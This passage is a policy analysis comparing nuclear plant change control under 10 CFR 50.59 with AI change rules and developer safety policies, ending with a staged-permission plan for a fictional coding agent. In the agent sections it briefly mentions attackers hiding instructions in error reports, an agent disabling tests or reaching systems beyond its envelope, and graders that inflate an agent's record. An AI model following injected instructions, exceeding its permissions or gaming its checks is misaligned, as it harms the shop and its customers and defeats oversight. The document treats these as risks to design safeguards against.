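Letting calculated risk decide would sometimes be sensible. Suppose failures of a minor valve contribute 4 × 10⁻⁸ to a plant's core damage frequency. Making the valve ten times as likely to fail would add 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the limit for one change. The usual guideline would require an amendment if the valve became more than twice as likely to fail, even though it hardly affects the plant's risk.

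The same calculation can expose weaknesses in the usual guideline. If failures of an important pump contribute 10⁻⁶, doubling them would add another 10⁻⁶, which is twice the proposed limit but could count as minimal under the existing guideline. A risk test would be stricter here, but the operator may choose either route, so the proposal can only increase the number of changes that pass. An operator that had already calculated the increase might struggle to defend the change as minimal, but one that relied on judgment would not need to calculate it.

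The NRC could avoid this asymmetry by requiring operators with an accepted risk model to use it for every change the model covers. That would catch some changes that now pass, but small changes would take more work.

Safety margins and defense in depth are supposed to limit such trade-offs. An operator might show that weakening a plant's containment hardly affects core damage frequency, because the containment acts mainly after the fuel is damaged. The separate limit on large early releases covers part of this problem, but it doesn't cover a release that comes after people nearby have had time to leave, which could still contaminate a large area. If every layer of protection had to be preserved, the operator would have to justify weakening the containment as well.

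The weak point is how an operator would prove it had met this requirement. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found that the NRC gives considerable detail on risk models and numerical limits but little on how to judge margins and defense in depth. The draft guide asks for "Documentation and justification of how safety margins are maintained" and has a similar line for defense in depth. The committee pointed out that these judgments are largely qualitative. NRC staff now check them when reviewing a risk-informed amendment, but under 50.59(e) the operator would make them without a prior check.

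This is the most important criticism of the new route, because margins and defense in depth protect against errors in the risk model. An analyst may underestimate the risk of a failure or leave it out. If the operator then treats a very small calculated increase in risk as evidence that the margins are adequate, the check on margins adds nothing to the risk calculation. Better guidance would require the operator to answer questions without using the model, such as whether the change makes two protections depend on the same pump, or how much time staff would have to act if the calculation were wrong.

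Those questions matter for software because nobody can estimate its likelihood of failure as confidently as a pump's, so a precise figure in a risk model may be little more than an assumption. The NRC asked the public whether its proposal deals adequately with plants that have moved to digital controls. The criterion on malfunctions with a different result would still apply, so operators would have to consider faults that duplicate systems share even if the calculated risk were low.

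The agency is also trying to encourage digital upgrades of more important equipment. In November it asked for comments on guidance that would remove wording seen as a barrier to replacing reactor protection systems, which shut down the reactor, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). An invented failure rate is harder to justify when the equipment is more important.

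### Approving a process for checking models

The July proposal would also relax the criterion on methods of analysis. An operator could adopt certain new methods without an amendment if the NRC had approved the operator's program for checking them.

The program would have three parts. Verification tests whether the software solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its predictions with experiments or plant measurements to see whether the equations are the right ones. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far the predictions may be from reality. A new rule, 10 CFR 50.221, would set requirements for these programs, and the operator would check a model more thoroughly when an error in it would create more risk.

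The NRC would have to approve the program for the particular method of evaluation, and would not accept a single generic program for every purpose. The new method would also have to meet the program's standards. According to the advisory committee's letter, the approach is for low- or medium-risk models. For these models, the NRC would approve the process an operator uses to decide whether to trust a model, and the operator would make each decision.

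The NRC mainly argues that analysis has improved greatly since operators wrote their original reports. The 1999 rule deliberately gave operators "only a small degree of flexibility" to adopt methods with less cautious results. The rule can now discourage them from using a more accurate program, because they first have to pay for an NRC review and wait for it to finish. The NRC also cites the US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computer models, and a standard the aviation industry is developing with support from the Federal Aviation Administration.

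A more accurate method can reduce the plant's real margin if the operator uses the extra room it reveals. Suppose the containment's pressure limit is 60 pounds per square inch and an old, conservative method predicts a peak of 55 after an accident. The operator can approve later changes that raise the peak by up to 5 in total. A new method predicts 48, with an uncertainty of 3, so the operator works with 51 and can now approve changes that raise the peak by up to 9, although the containment is no stronger. This may be acceptable if the uncertainty really is 3. If the analysts have overlooked something, the plant has less margin to absorb the error than it had under the old method.

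The two changes to 50.59 could also interact. Suppose a risk model assumes that a plant needs both of its cooling pumps after a certain accident, and each pump fails one time in 100. Cooling then fails in about one case in 50. If a new analysis shows that one pump is enough, and the pumps fail independently, cooling fails in one case in 10,000. Much of this accident's contribution to core damage frequency would disappear, making room for other changes. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because a common fault can disable both pumps, and many risk models already use realistic assumptions. Still, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested stating explicitly that the rule on modeling covers risk assessments as well as traditional safety analyses, so an error in one could carry over into the other.

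Operators also need to keep a change of calculation method separate from a change to the plant. NRC staff warned in 1997 that comparing results from different methods isn't valid. Suppose smaller pumps raise the peak fuel temperature by 40°F under either method, and the new method gives results 60°F lower than the old one. An operator that used the old method for the old pumps and the new method for the new pumps would report a 20°F improvement. The operator should use the same method for both, and the final guidance could require that.

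Past failures give mixed evidence about approving a process instead of each method. A validation program that required a comparison with another computer model might have caught Mitsubishi's flow error at San Onofre, but probably not the unfamiliar type of vibration. Approving each method individually isn't a guarantee either, since the NRC had approved the Crossflow method even though it relied on laboratory calibration. Any approved program should therefore require testing the model under conditions close to those in which the operator will use it.

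The NRC and its advisory committee disagree about who would benefit most. The agency expects the change to be particularly useful for new types of reactor, whose operators could improve their methods as they collect data. The committee thought that established suppliers would find the approach attractive but that developers of new reactors might find it difficult, because they have so little operating experience for validating a model. Both may be right, since a developer can't do much validation before its first reactor runs but could have a strong case for updating its model several years later.

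### Objections from the states and views from industry

In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), dated August 31, eleven state attorneys general urged the NRC to withdraw the whole proposal. They objected mainly to provisions such as earlier construction, longer licenses and lighter quality assurance for repeat designs, and did not discuss 50.59 or probabilistic risk assessment.

Several of their arguments still apply to self-approval. They objected to letting companies decide which equipment deserves the strictest quality checks, since a company may put speed ahead of safety. They also wanted the NRC to limit alternative ways of complying to companies with established safety records, and to publish every request and decision on a website. The equivalent for 50.59(e) would be a public list of self-approved changes with the calculated increase from each, which would make it much easier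 to see how the increases add up.

The attorneys general also complained that the comment period was too short. The NRC allowed 45 days and refused requests for more, while several other major proposals were open at once. It had extended the period to 120 days for a large reactor rule proposed in 2024. The advisory committee supported the July package overall but was also uneasy about its breadth and speed. It asked the staff to look for gaps, contradictions and adverse interactions before making the rule final.

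The clearest evidence of industry opinion in the NRC notice concerns a related proposal on emergency cooling, 10 CFR 50.46a. The Nuclear Energy Institute, Westinghouse and an association of boiling water reactor owners had supported treating breaks in the largest pipes as too unlikely to include among the accidents a plant must be designed for. They wanted a separate rule for this, partly because of concerns about the schedule. The Union of Concerned Scientists and two members of the public opposed any approach that would allow fuel to escape from its tubes and disperse during an accident. The NRC adopted a version of the risk-based approach and asked for comments on how much it might help power uprates.

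In some ways, 50.46a is a more careful model for self-approval than 50.59(e). An operator would need the NRC to approve its process for evaluating changes before it could use that process to make changes without further permission. It would also have to report those changes to the NRC periodically. Increases in risk would have to be very small, and the plant's overall risk would have to stay small. The draft criteria also cover monitoring of the plant's performance, which is absent from the NRC's explanation of 50.59(e). It is hard to see why operators should need less oversight when they use risk results for the much wider range of changes under 50.59.

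Inspections would therefore matter a great deal. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that early audits of self-approved changes focus on margins and defense in depth, and that the NRC revise its guidance if it finds problems. This is good advice, but the inspection procedure the NRC adopted in July sets no minimum number of 50.59 reviews.

Inspectors are also starting to use more numerical tests. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes new thresholds that may let the NRC close lower-risk issues sooner. If inspectors use the same risk model as the operator, one error in that model could lead the operator to approve a change and the inspector to dismiss the problem it causes. An inspector could make this less likely by checking a few changes against the plant itself,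 starting with those whose calculated risk increases are just below the limit.

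## How do current AI rules separate small changes from large ones?

Several AI laws and company policies require a new assessment when an AI system has changed enough. The company making the change usually decides whether it has, as under 50.59. But a reactor change that fails the 50.59 test needs NRC approval, while most AI rules only require the company to reassess the system and sometimes to tell a regulator or the public.

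An AI system can change in two main ways. Its developer can retrain or replace the model, the trained program that produces the system's answers and actions, or someone can give the same model new tools, access or authority. Suppose a company has an AI agent that prepares payments for an employee to send, and then lets the agent send them itself. The model is the same, but its mistakes can now cost money before anyone sees them. Lawmakers and developers wrote most of the current tests for separating small changes from large ones with changes to the model in mind, so the tests often miss a change like this one, with some important exceptions.

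### The EU test for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or guide medical treatment, to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. The assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Providers conduct the assessment themselves for hiring and most other uses the Act lists, but an outside certification body must assess many medical devices.

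A later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or one that alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system should be treated as a new one, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, which gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

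These rules don't apply yet. An amendment moved their start to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry.

Like 50.59, the EU test compares a change with a document that the company wrote. A provider can describe some changes in its first assessment, such as how a system that keeps learning after release may adapt, and later make them without a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that first assessment. A broad plan takes more work at first but avoids reassessments later. Its safety depends on the evidence behind it, and a provider that assesses its own system has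 an incentive to plan for a wide range of changes while testing only a few.

Schnurr, writing for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to judge employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyzes videos. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification, and the retailer may replace the vendor as the provider of the changed system, with all of a provider's duties.

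Smaller changes are harder to classify. The department might use the system for every job the company advertises, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. Lowering that score changes no code or training data, but it can change who gets an interview. In June 2026, Schnurr noted that the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on substantial modification.

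Assessing each system separately can also miss effects on others. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate how risky surgery is for each patient. Its scores feed a second system that advises on anesthesia and a third that warns staff if patients deteriorate afterward. The first system's provider retrains it on a larger group of patients, as its change plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the other two were tested with the old scores, and the warning system may now perform worse though it hasn't changed. None of the three has had a substantial modification, so the Act would probably not require anyone to reassess them together. Under 50.59, an operator must at least look for a change's indirect effects on other equipment.

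General-purpose systems such as chatbots have no baseline, because no one has assessed them for a particular high-risk purpose. A company that builds a chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the model hasn't changed. The rules are much less clear when a company gives the chatbot to all its employees and some in the personnel department use it to compare résumés.

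Schnurr finds the Act least suited to agents that can plan and use tools. An agent connected to a company's records might start doing high-risk work that no one deliberately assigned to it. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 partly address this. They cover agents that coordinate linked actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to another law firm's summary, Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*.

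### A compute threshold and a code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply to whoever provides the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on who counts as a provider, which Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* discusses, include a numerical test for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is:

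3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ operations

If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of a standard value instead. Its duties as a provider cover only the modification.

This threshold is the closest equivalent in these rules to a reactor's power limit, because it is a single number that a company can calculate beforehand. However, computing power is a much poorer guide to danger than heat is. Further training that removes a model's safeguards can use a tiny fraction of the original computing power. Connecting an agent to a bank account uses no training, so it could never cross the threshold.

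Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties, and following a voluntary code of practice is one way to meet them. Companies that don't sign the code must show that they comply in another way. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code assumed that the extra duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

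Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the code, a developer writes a report justifying why its model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Examples include further training, "access to additional tools", and material changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems. Serious incidents and near misses can also count.

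If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. It sends the updated report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, within five business days of confirming the update. The office can allow up to 15 business days if the developer first sends an interim report. The developer doesn't need the office's approval to go ahead.

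The code also partly addresses small changes that add up. A developer must provide an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, even if no single change was large enough to require one. The developer can skip this update in a few cases, such as when the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (roughly, what it has the means to do) have not changed since the last report. A developer that had added several minor tools could therefore not use that exemption, even if none of the tools was material on its own.

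### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report, but not to get approval, when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide that a model has changed enough to count. These developers therefore write the criteria they apply, while nuclear operators apply criteria written by the NRC.

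SB 53 also covers some changes in how a model is used. By default, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A summary could reveal that a company had given an existing model much more authority over its research, but only if the company had assessed the risk.

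New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An incident report can show that a company misjudged a change, but only after something has gone wrong.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits will take place whether or not a developer has changed a model. Auditors could still improve how developers handle changes by sampling those a developer judged too small to reassess, much as NRC inspectors sample screenings under 50.59. This would test judgments that no one outside the developer normally sees.

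### From numbers to judgment in developers' policies

The main AI developers also have their own policies for severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares policies from twelve companies, identifies capability thresholds as a shared feature. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. A developer therefore has to decide when a changed model might have reached one.

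Early policies set numerical thresholds for effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. In 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. OpenAI's draft policy of that year called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training.

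Anthropic (2026) reports in its record of changes to the policy that one round of tests in 2024 finished three days late, and that the company then lengthened the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work. It had also planned a "6x scaling buffer", a margin meant to ensure that tests would give warning before a model became dangerous, but found that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence.

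Developers now mostly rely on judgments about whether a model has become "significantly" or "materially" more capable. In one way this is more sensible than a fixed computing threshold, because a model can gain important abilities with little extra computing power. But the judgments are harder to challenge. With a fixed testing deadline, an outsider could check whether a test was three days late, while it is much harder to show that a company wrongly decided an improvement was not significant.

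Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behavior or automated research.

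Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each risk report and any resulting plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic consults on the policy. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report. This safeguard is useful because that argument could justify almost any step while competitors are moving quickly.

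OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards don't address. This can include an existing model if OpenAI significantly changes the conditions of its release, for example by adding major features or letting customers train it further. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

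OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations in California and the EU. Its triggers for updating a model report closely follow the European code. The code lists additional tools as an example of a trigger, but OpenAI mentions further training, riskier uses or integrations into its own systems, and serious incidents. At the six-month check, OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities "have not materially changed", whereas the code's exemption requires that neither the model's capabilities nor its affordances have changed at all. OpenAI may apply the stricter test in practice, but its published wording would let it overlook a series of minor new tools.

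Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the term "substantial modification", as the EU does, but defines it by capability. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first general release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if this could undermine the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. To check, staff compare versions after each round of further training, using general benchmarks and sometimes shortened danger tests.

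*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in the Frontier Risk newsletter, calls the latest version of the framework an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. The same criticism applies to the other two companies, though less strongly to Anthropic, which has to publish its analysis and sometimes obtain an external review.

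| Rule or policy | What triggers a fresh assessment or new duties | Who applies the test | Who is told | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | The provider or whoever modifies the system | An EU database, for most listed uses | An outside body for some systems, otherwise no one |
| EU compute threshold | A modification using over a third of the original training compute | The company modifying the model | The Commission, for the most capable models | No one |
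| EU code of practice | Reasonable grounds to think the safety justification no longer holds | The developer | The AI Office | No one outside the company |
| California SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The developer | The public | No one outside the company |
| Anthropic | A significantly more capable model, or a riskier internal one | Anthropic | The public, the board and the trust | Senior executives, and sometimes the board and the trust |
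| OpenAI | A deployment that could reach a threshold its safeguards don't cover | OpenAI | The public, through reports at launch | Company leaders |
| Google DeepMind | A material gain in capability that could undermine the safety case | Google DeepMind | Governments, in some serious cases | An internal governance body |

### When only the permissions change

If the company in the earlier example lets its agent send payments, these rules probably won't require it to reassess anything. Paying invoices isn't one of the AI Act's high-risk uses. SB 53 refers to modified models, and the agent's model is unmodified. The European code lists new tools, but it binds the model's developer, who may not know what one customer has connected to the model. The developer would have to act only if such uses materially changed the model's overall risk.

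The AI Act would work better if the agent were already a high-risk system. Suppose a hiring tool stops recommending which applicants to reject and starts rejecting them automatically. Its purpose is arguably the same, but removing the human decision could affect its compliance with the human oversight requirement. Unless the provider had planned for the change, it could well be a substantial modification.

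Developers' policies have a few similar exceptions for their own use of AI. Anthropic's risk reports must cover any internal model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research. One of the company's thresholds also depends on AI systems' capabilities, whether they have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and whether people rely on them heavily. But the 30-day rule compares a model with others whose risks Anthropic has already analyzed. If the company gave a model more access after covering it in a report, it isn't clear that the rule would require a new analysis before the next regular report.

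Google DeepMind reviews high-risk internal deployments, such as using a model to build security systems or automate AI research, once the model reaches a relevant capability level. An internal body must accept the remaining risk before the deployment begins. This review is a check on the authority a model receives, but a model below those levels could receive the same authority without it.

Developers have a reasonable argument for focusing on the model. Google DeepMind tries to test models with the kinds of tools and extra computing power that people are likely to add later. If a model can't carry out a dangerous task even with those tools, adding one of them shouldn't require another test. The 102 percent assumption in reactor accident analyses is similar.

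But this defense works only for tools that the testers anticipated, and mainly for severe dangers such as weapons or cyberattacks. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon is little help in predicting how often it would pay a fraudulent invoice. That depends on the customer's payment limits, records and staff checks. The developer can't see these, and the customer, who can, usually knows much less about the model. So the claim that current rules rarely screen new permissions is too strong for the European code and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, but largely right for the companies that decide what an agent may do in their own business.

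Some developers also publish principles for model behavior, which bear more directly on authority. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) bases its models' behavior on faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight. Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Such principles may make a model safer with the permissions it has, but they do not provide a procedure for deciding whether it should have more.

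Anthropic addresses that decision in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its description of how its Claude models should think and act. The company expects to allow AI systems a wider range of independent actions as trust in their values and behavior grows. It regards giving them high-stakes power that people can't take back as a much more serious step. This resembles the NRC's particular caution about amendments with irreversible consequences. But the constitution doesn't specify how to measure trust, how large each step should be, or who outside Anthropic, if anyone, would have to agree.

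## Could an AI agent's permissions be widened in the same way?

A company could borrow the NRC's method without a new law. It could write down what an AI agent may do, sort proposed changes by their effect on that baseline, and widen the agent's authority in steps, with a review at each one. The example below applies this method to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software. The company and agent are fictional, and the figures are illustrative.

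### A coding agent's operating envelope

An online shop uses an agent that proposes about 200 changes to the shop's code each week. An engineer reviews each proposal and merges the good ones, which means adding them to the shared main copy of the code. Another engineer later deploys the merged code to the live website. The shop wants the agent to merge its own changes and eventually to deploy them too.

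Six dimensions describe the agent's operating envelope at each stage:

| Dimension | Propose (now) | Merge | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Edit a private copy of the code and run tests | Also merge into the main copy | Also run the release program |
| Systems reached | Code repositories | Code repositories | Repositories and the live website |
| Spending on computing | $50 an hour | $50 an hour | $100 an hour |
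| Reversibility | An engineer can discard a proposal | Staff can undo a merge in minutes | Staff can restore old code, but not always lost data |
| Time unsupervised | 1 hour | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| Number of agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, has a similar "Agent Operating Envelope". The envelope covers accounts, data, tools and the outside parties an agent deals with, as well as how long the permission lasts and when someone must revoke it. The framework allows a company to authorize less than its technology could support. For example, the shop's agent may be able to deploy code long before the shop has good reason to let it.

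The shop also needs a counterpart to the safety analysis report that lists the failures the shop has considered, the safeguards against each, and the likely damage. The main safeguards are automated tests, the engineer's review, and the ability to restore an earlier version of the code.

As at Millstone, the documents are useful only if they match practice. The shop should regularly compare the passwords and access rights the agent holds with those in the envelope. Nuclear companies must similarly track and count their uranium and plutonium. A blog post, *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, points out that the industry has no such accounting for the AI it now uses to write license applications.

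### Eight screening questions

The shop fixes a few limits that protect its barriers, such as the engineer's review and the spending cap. Only a reviewer outside the agent's team may change these. The team may change other parts of the envelope itself if the answer to each of these questions is no, or if any increase under the first four is minimal:

| 50.59 criterion | Question about the agent |
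|---|---|
| (i) | Would a known failure, such as a bug reaching customers, become more frequent? |
| (ii) | Would a safeguard, such as the automated tests, become more likely to fail? |
| (iii) | Would a known failure do more damage? |
| (iv) | Would the failure of a safeguard do more damage? |
| (v) | Could a type of failure occur that the shop has not analyzed? |
| (vi) | Could a safeguard fail with a result that the shop has not analyzed? |
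| (vii) | Would the change exceed or alter a fixed limit on a barrier? |
| (viii) | Would the shop start measuring the agent's reliability in a different way? |

For damage, the shop can copy the NRC's formula for radiation doses. Its worst known failure is a bug that stops customers from paying until staff restore the old code. The shop estimates that this would cost $20,000, and it has set a limit of $100,000:

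largest minimal increase = 0.10 × ($100,000 − $20,000) = $8,000

Money is a convenient measure of harm, but a poor one for some harms. The shop would need separate limits for those, such as a cap on the number of customers whose personal data a failure could expose.

### Three requests

The agent's team first asks to let it propose changes to a second repository, which holds the code for the shop's internal sales reports. The same tests apply, an engineer still reviews every proposal, and a bug there would do less harm than one on the payment page. The team still has to look for indirect effects. If 50 more proposals a week made the engineers hurry, their reviews would be a weaker safeguard. The shop has assigned another engineer to the reviews, so the team can approve this request itself and keep a record.

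Suppose the team also wanted the agent to read customers' error reports so that it could find bugs. Even read-only access would carry a risk, because anyone can write an error report, and an attacker could hide instructions in one that the agent might follow. The request would need outside review unless the shop had already analyzed this type of failure.

The second request is to let the agent merge its own changes. This would remove the engineer's review, so the request fails the question about barriers however good the agent is. If the team has evidence that the agent makes fewer mistakes than the engineers do, that could be a strong reason to approve the request, but the team can't approve it itself.

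The third request, to let the agent deploy code, fails on several questions. A faulty release could reach every customer before anyone noticed. The shop estimates that the worst known failure would now cost $60,000, an increase of $40,000, which is five times the permitted increase. A release can also delete customer records, and restoring the old code won't bring them back. The reviewer might approve deployment in general but exclude any change that alters stored data.

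The question about methods matters even when no one has asked for more authority. If the shop replaced its engineers' error counts with an AI grader that misses more bugs, the agent's record would improve even though its work had not. The team could then use the better record to justify the next request.

### Hold points and a way back

The reviewer approves merging in steps. For the first four weeks, the agent only records which changes it would have merged, and the engineers still decide. This gives the shop 800 decisions to compare before the agent has any new authority.

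| Step | What the agent may do | Hold point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record which changes it would merge | After 4 weeks |
| 2 | Merge 20 minor changes a week, which an engineer checks within a day | After 4 weeks |
| 3 | Merge 100 changes a week, of which engineers check a random quarter | After 8 weeks |
| 4 | Merge all 200, of which engineers check a random tenth | After 15 weeks |
| 5 | Deploy to 1 percent of customers | A new application |

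The length of each step limits what it can show. If an agent makes n independent changes without a serious fault, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of serious faults is below roughly 3 ÷ n:

- Step 2: 80 merges, so the rate is probably below 3.8 percent
- Step 4: 3,000 merges, so the rate is probably below 0.1 percent

These figures assume that engineers would find every serious fault. At step 4 they check a tenth of the merges, so they would have direct evidence from 300 changes, which supports a limit of only 1 percent. The early steps can reveal gross problems, but they can't rule out rare ones. Some faults also take time to appear, as the steam dryer cracks did at Quad Cities. An agent might introduce a security weakness that no one exploits for months, so engineers should re-examine older merges at later hold points.

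The shop also sets limits beforehand. If staff have to undo more than 2 percent of the merges, the agent returns to the previous step. If it disables a test or reaches a system outside its envelope, it loses its new permissions at once. The team may not relax these limits during a step.

Taking away a permission doesn't repair the damage, so the shop must be able to cancel the agent's access within minutes, find everything it has merged, and restore the last version that an engineer reviewed. The shop also needs to keep enough engineers familiar with the code to take over the reviews. Keeping them becomes harder the longer the agent works well, because the shop will be tempted to move them to other jobs. It could rehearse the return to human review every three months, and let each permission expire unless the reviewer renews it.

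### Published proposals for staged authority

In 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed regulating the most capable AI models through safety standards, developer registration, and compliance enforcement. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that other researchers then studied how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this kind of work, found that researchers who draw on domestic nuclear safety regulation are quite optimistic about adapting it to AI. One of their ideas is "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show that certain risks are below a set threshold.

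These proposals mostly concern what developers may build or release. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) comes closer to the shop's problem. It defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An agent at the lowest level helps only when asked. At the highest level, the user can only watch the agent or switch it off.

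Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, should issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit the agent and an argument, with evidence, that it operates at or below a stated level of autonomy. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate for that agent, its tools and its environment. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, so the developer would have to renew it, though minor updates might go through a faster process. This resembles a license amendment more closely than anything in current AI law does.

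The levels are less useful for judging how much damage an agent could do. An agent that merges code without approval and one that deploys it without approval could be at the same level, although only the second can take down the website. Feng and colleagues partly address this by separating autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision. They also recognize that a user who approves everything without reading it provides little protection.

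In the proposed test, evaluators would first run an agent without help, then add more human involvement until it completes enough tasks. They would assign the highest level to an agent that succeeds alone. But an agent can complete a task by doing something reckless, so evaluators would also need to examine how it succeeded.

Two proposals from 2026 deal with individual actions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides an agent's authority into separate dimensions, such as the largest order it may place. New evidence can justify widening one dimension without changing the others. Each change in the agent's overall authority starts a new numbered "epoch", and a record of these epochs could help the shop see how small changes add up.

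*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) divides actions into those an agent may take alone, those at the boundary, which it must ask about, and those outside, which it must refer to someone or not take. Where the boundary is uncertain, the proposal sets a minimum probability that the action is authorized, which rises with the action's severity. For example, the shop might require 90 percent before the agent renames a file but 99.9 percent before it deletes one. This is sensible if the probability is reliable. If the agent makes the estimate, the same bad reasoning that leads it to try to delete the file could also make deletion seem authorized.

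In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf object to using AI to write nuclear licensing documents. They explain that licensing usually has several stages, from design review to decommissioning, each ending in an authorization. They stress that the documents exist so that the people responsible for a risk understand and control it. Their objection is also a warning for companies that might use change control for AI agents, and it is strongest where no one checks the draft carefully. If the shop's agent answered its own eight screening questions and a busy manager signed the result, the shop would have the paperwork of change control without much of the protection.

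### One number or many

An agent's authority has no single measure comparable to a reactor's thermal power. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to classify or measure even an agent's degree of autonomy, which is one aspect of its authority.

The six dimensions in the example have three possible settings each, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible envelopes. If the shop started from the narrowest envelope and widened only one dimension in each test, it could test 12 of the other 728. It would learn little about combinations, which can matter more than any one setting. For example, one agent with a spending limit of $50 an hour can spend $50 in an hour, but twenty such agents running for eight hours can spend $8,000 under the same hourly limit.

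This objection applies more to the analogy with power uprates than to the one with 50.59, which covers pumps, procedures and software without reducing them to a common number. The shop also doesn't need to approve all 729 envelopes. It can approve three or four that it has tested as a whole and forbid everything else. *AI-GRACE* similarly has companies judge the whole envelope, including simultaneous actions and total exposure. By forbidding the rest, the shop gives up some useful combinations that might have been safe.

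### What happens when one agent becomes nine

Reactor engineers can use physics to predict what will happen between two tested power levels, but nobody has an equivalent theory for AI agents. The engineers' predictions can be badly wrong, as they were at Quad Cities, though physics also helped them find and fix the cause there.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of how hard prediction is. The researchers compared a single coding agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders. All nine agents in the team used the same model, and the coders could not message each other. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each arrangement about 30 times.

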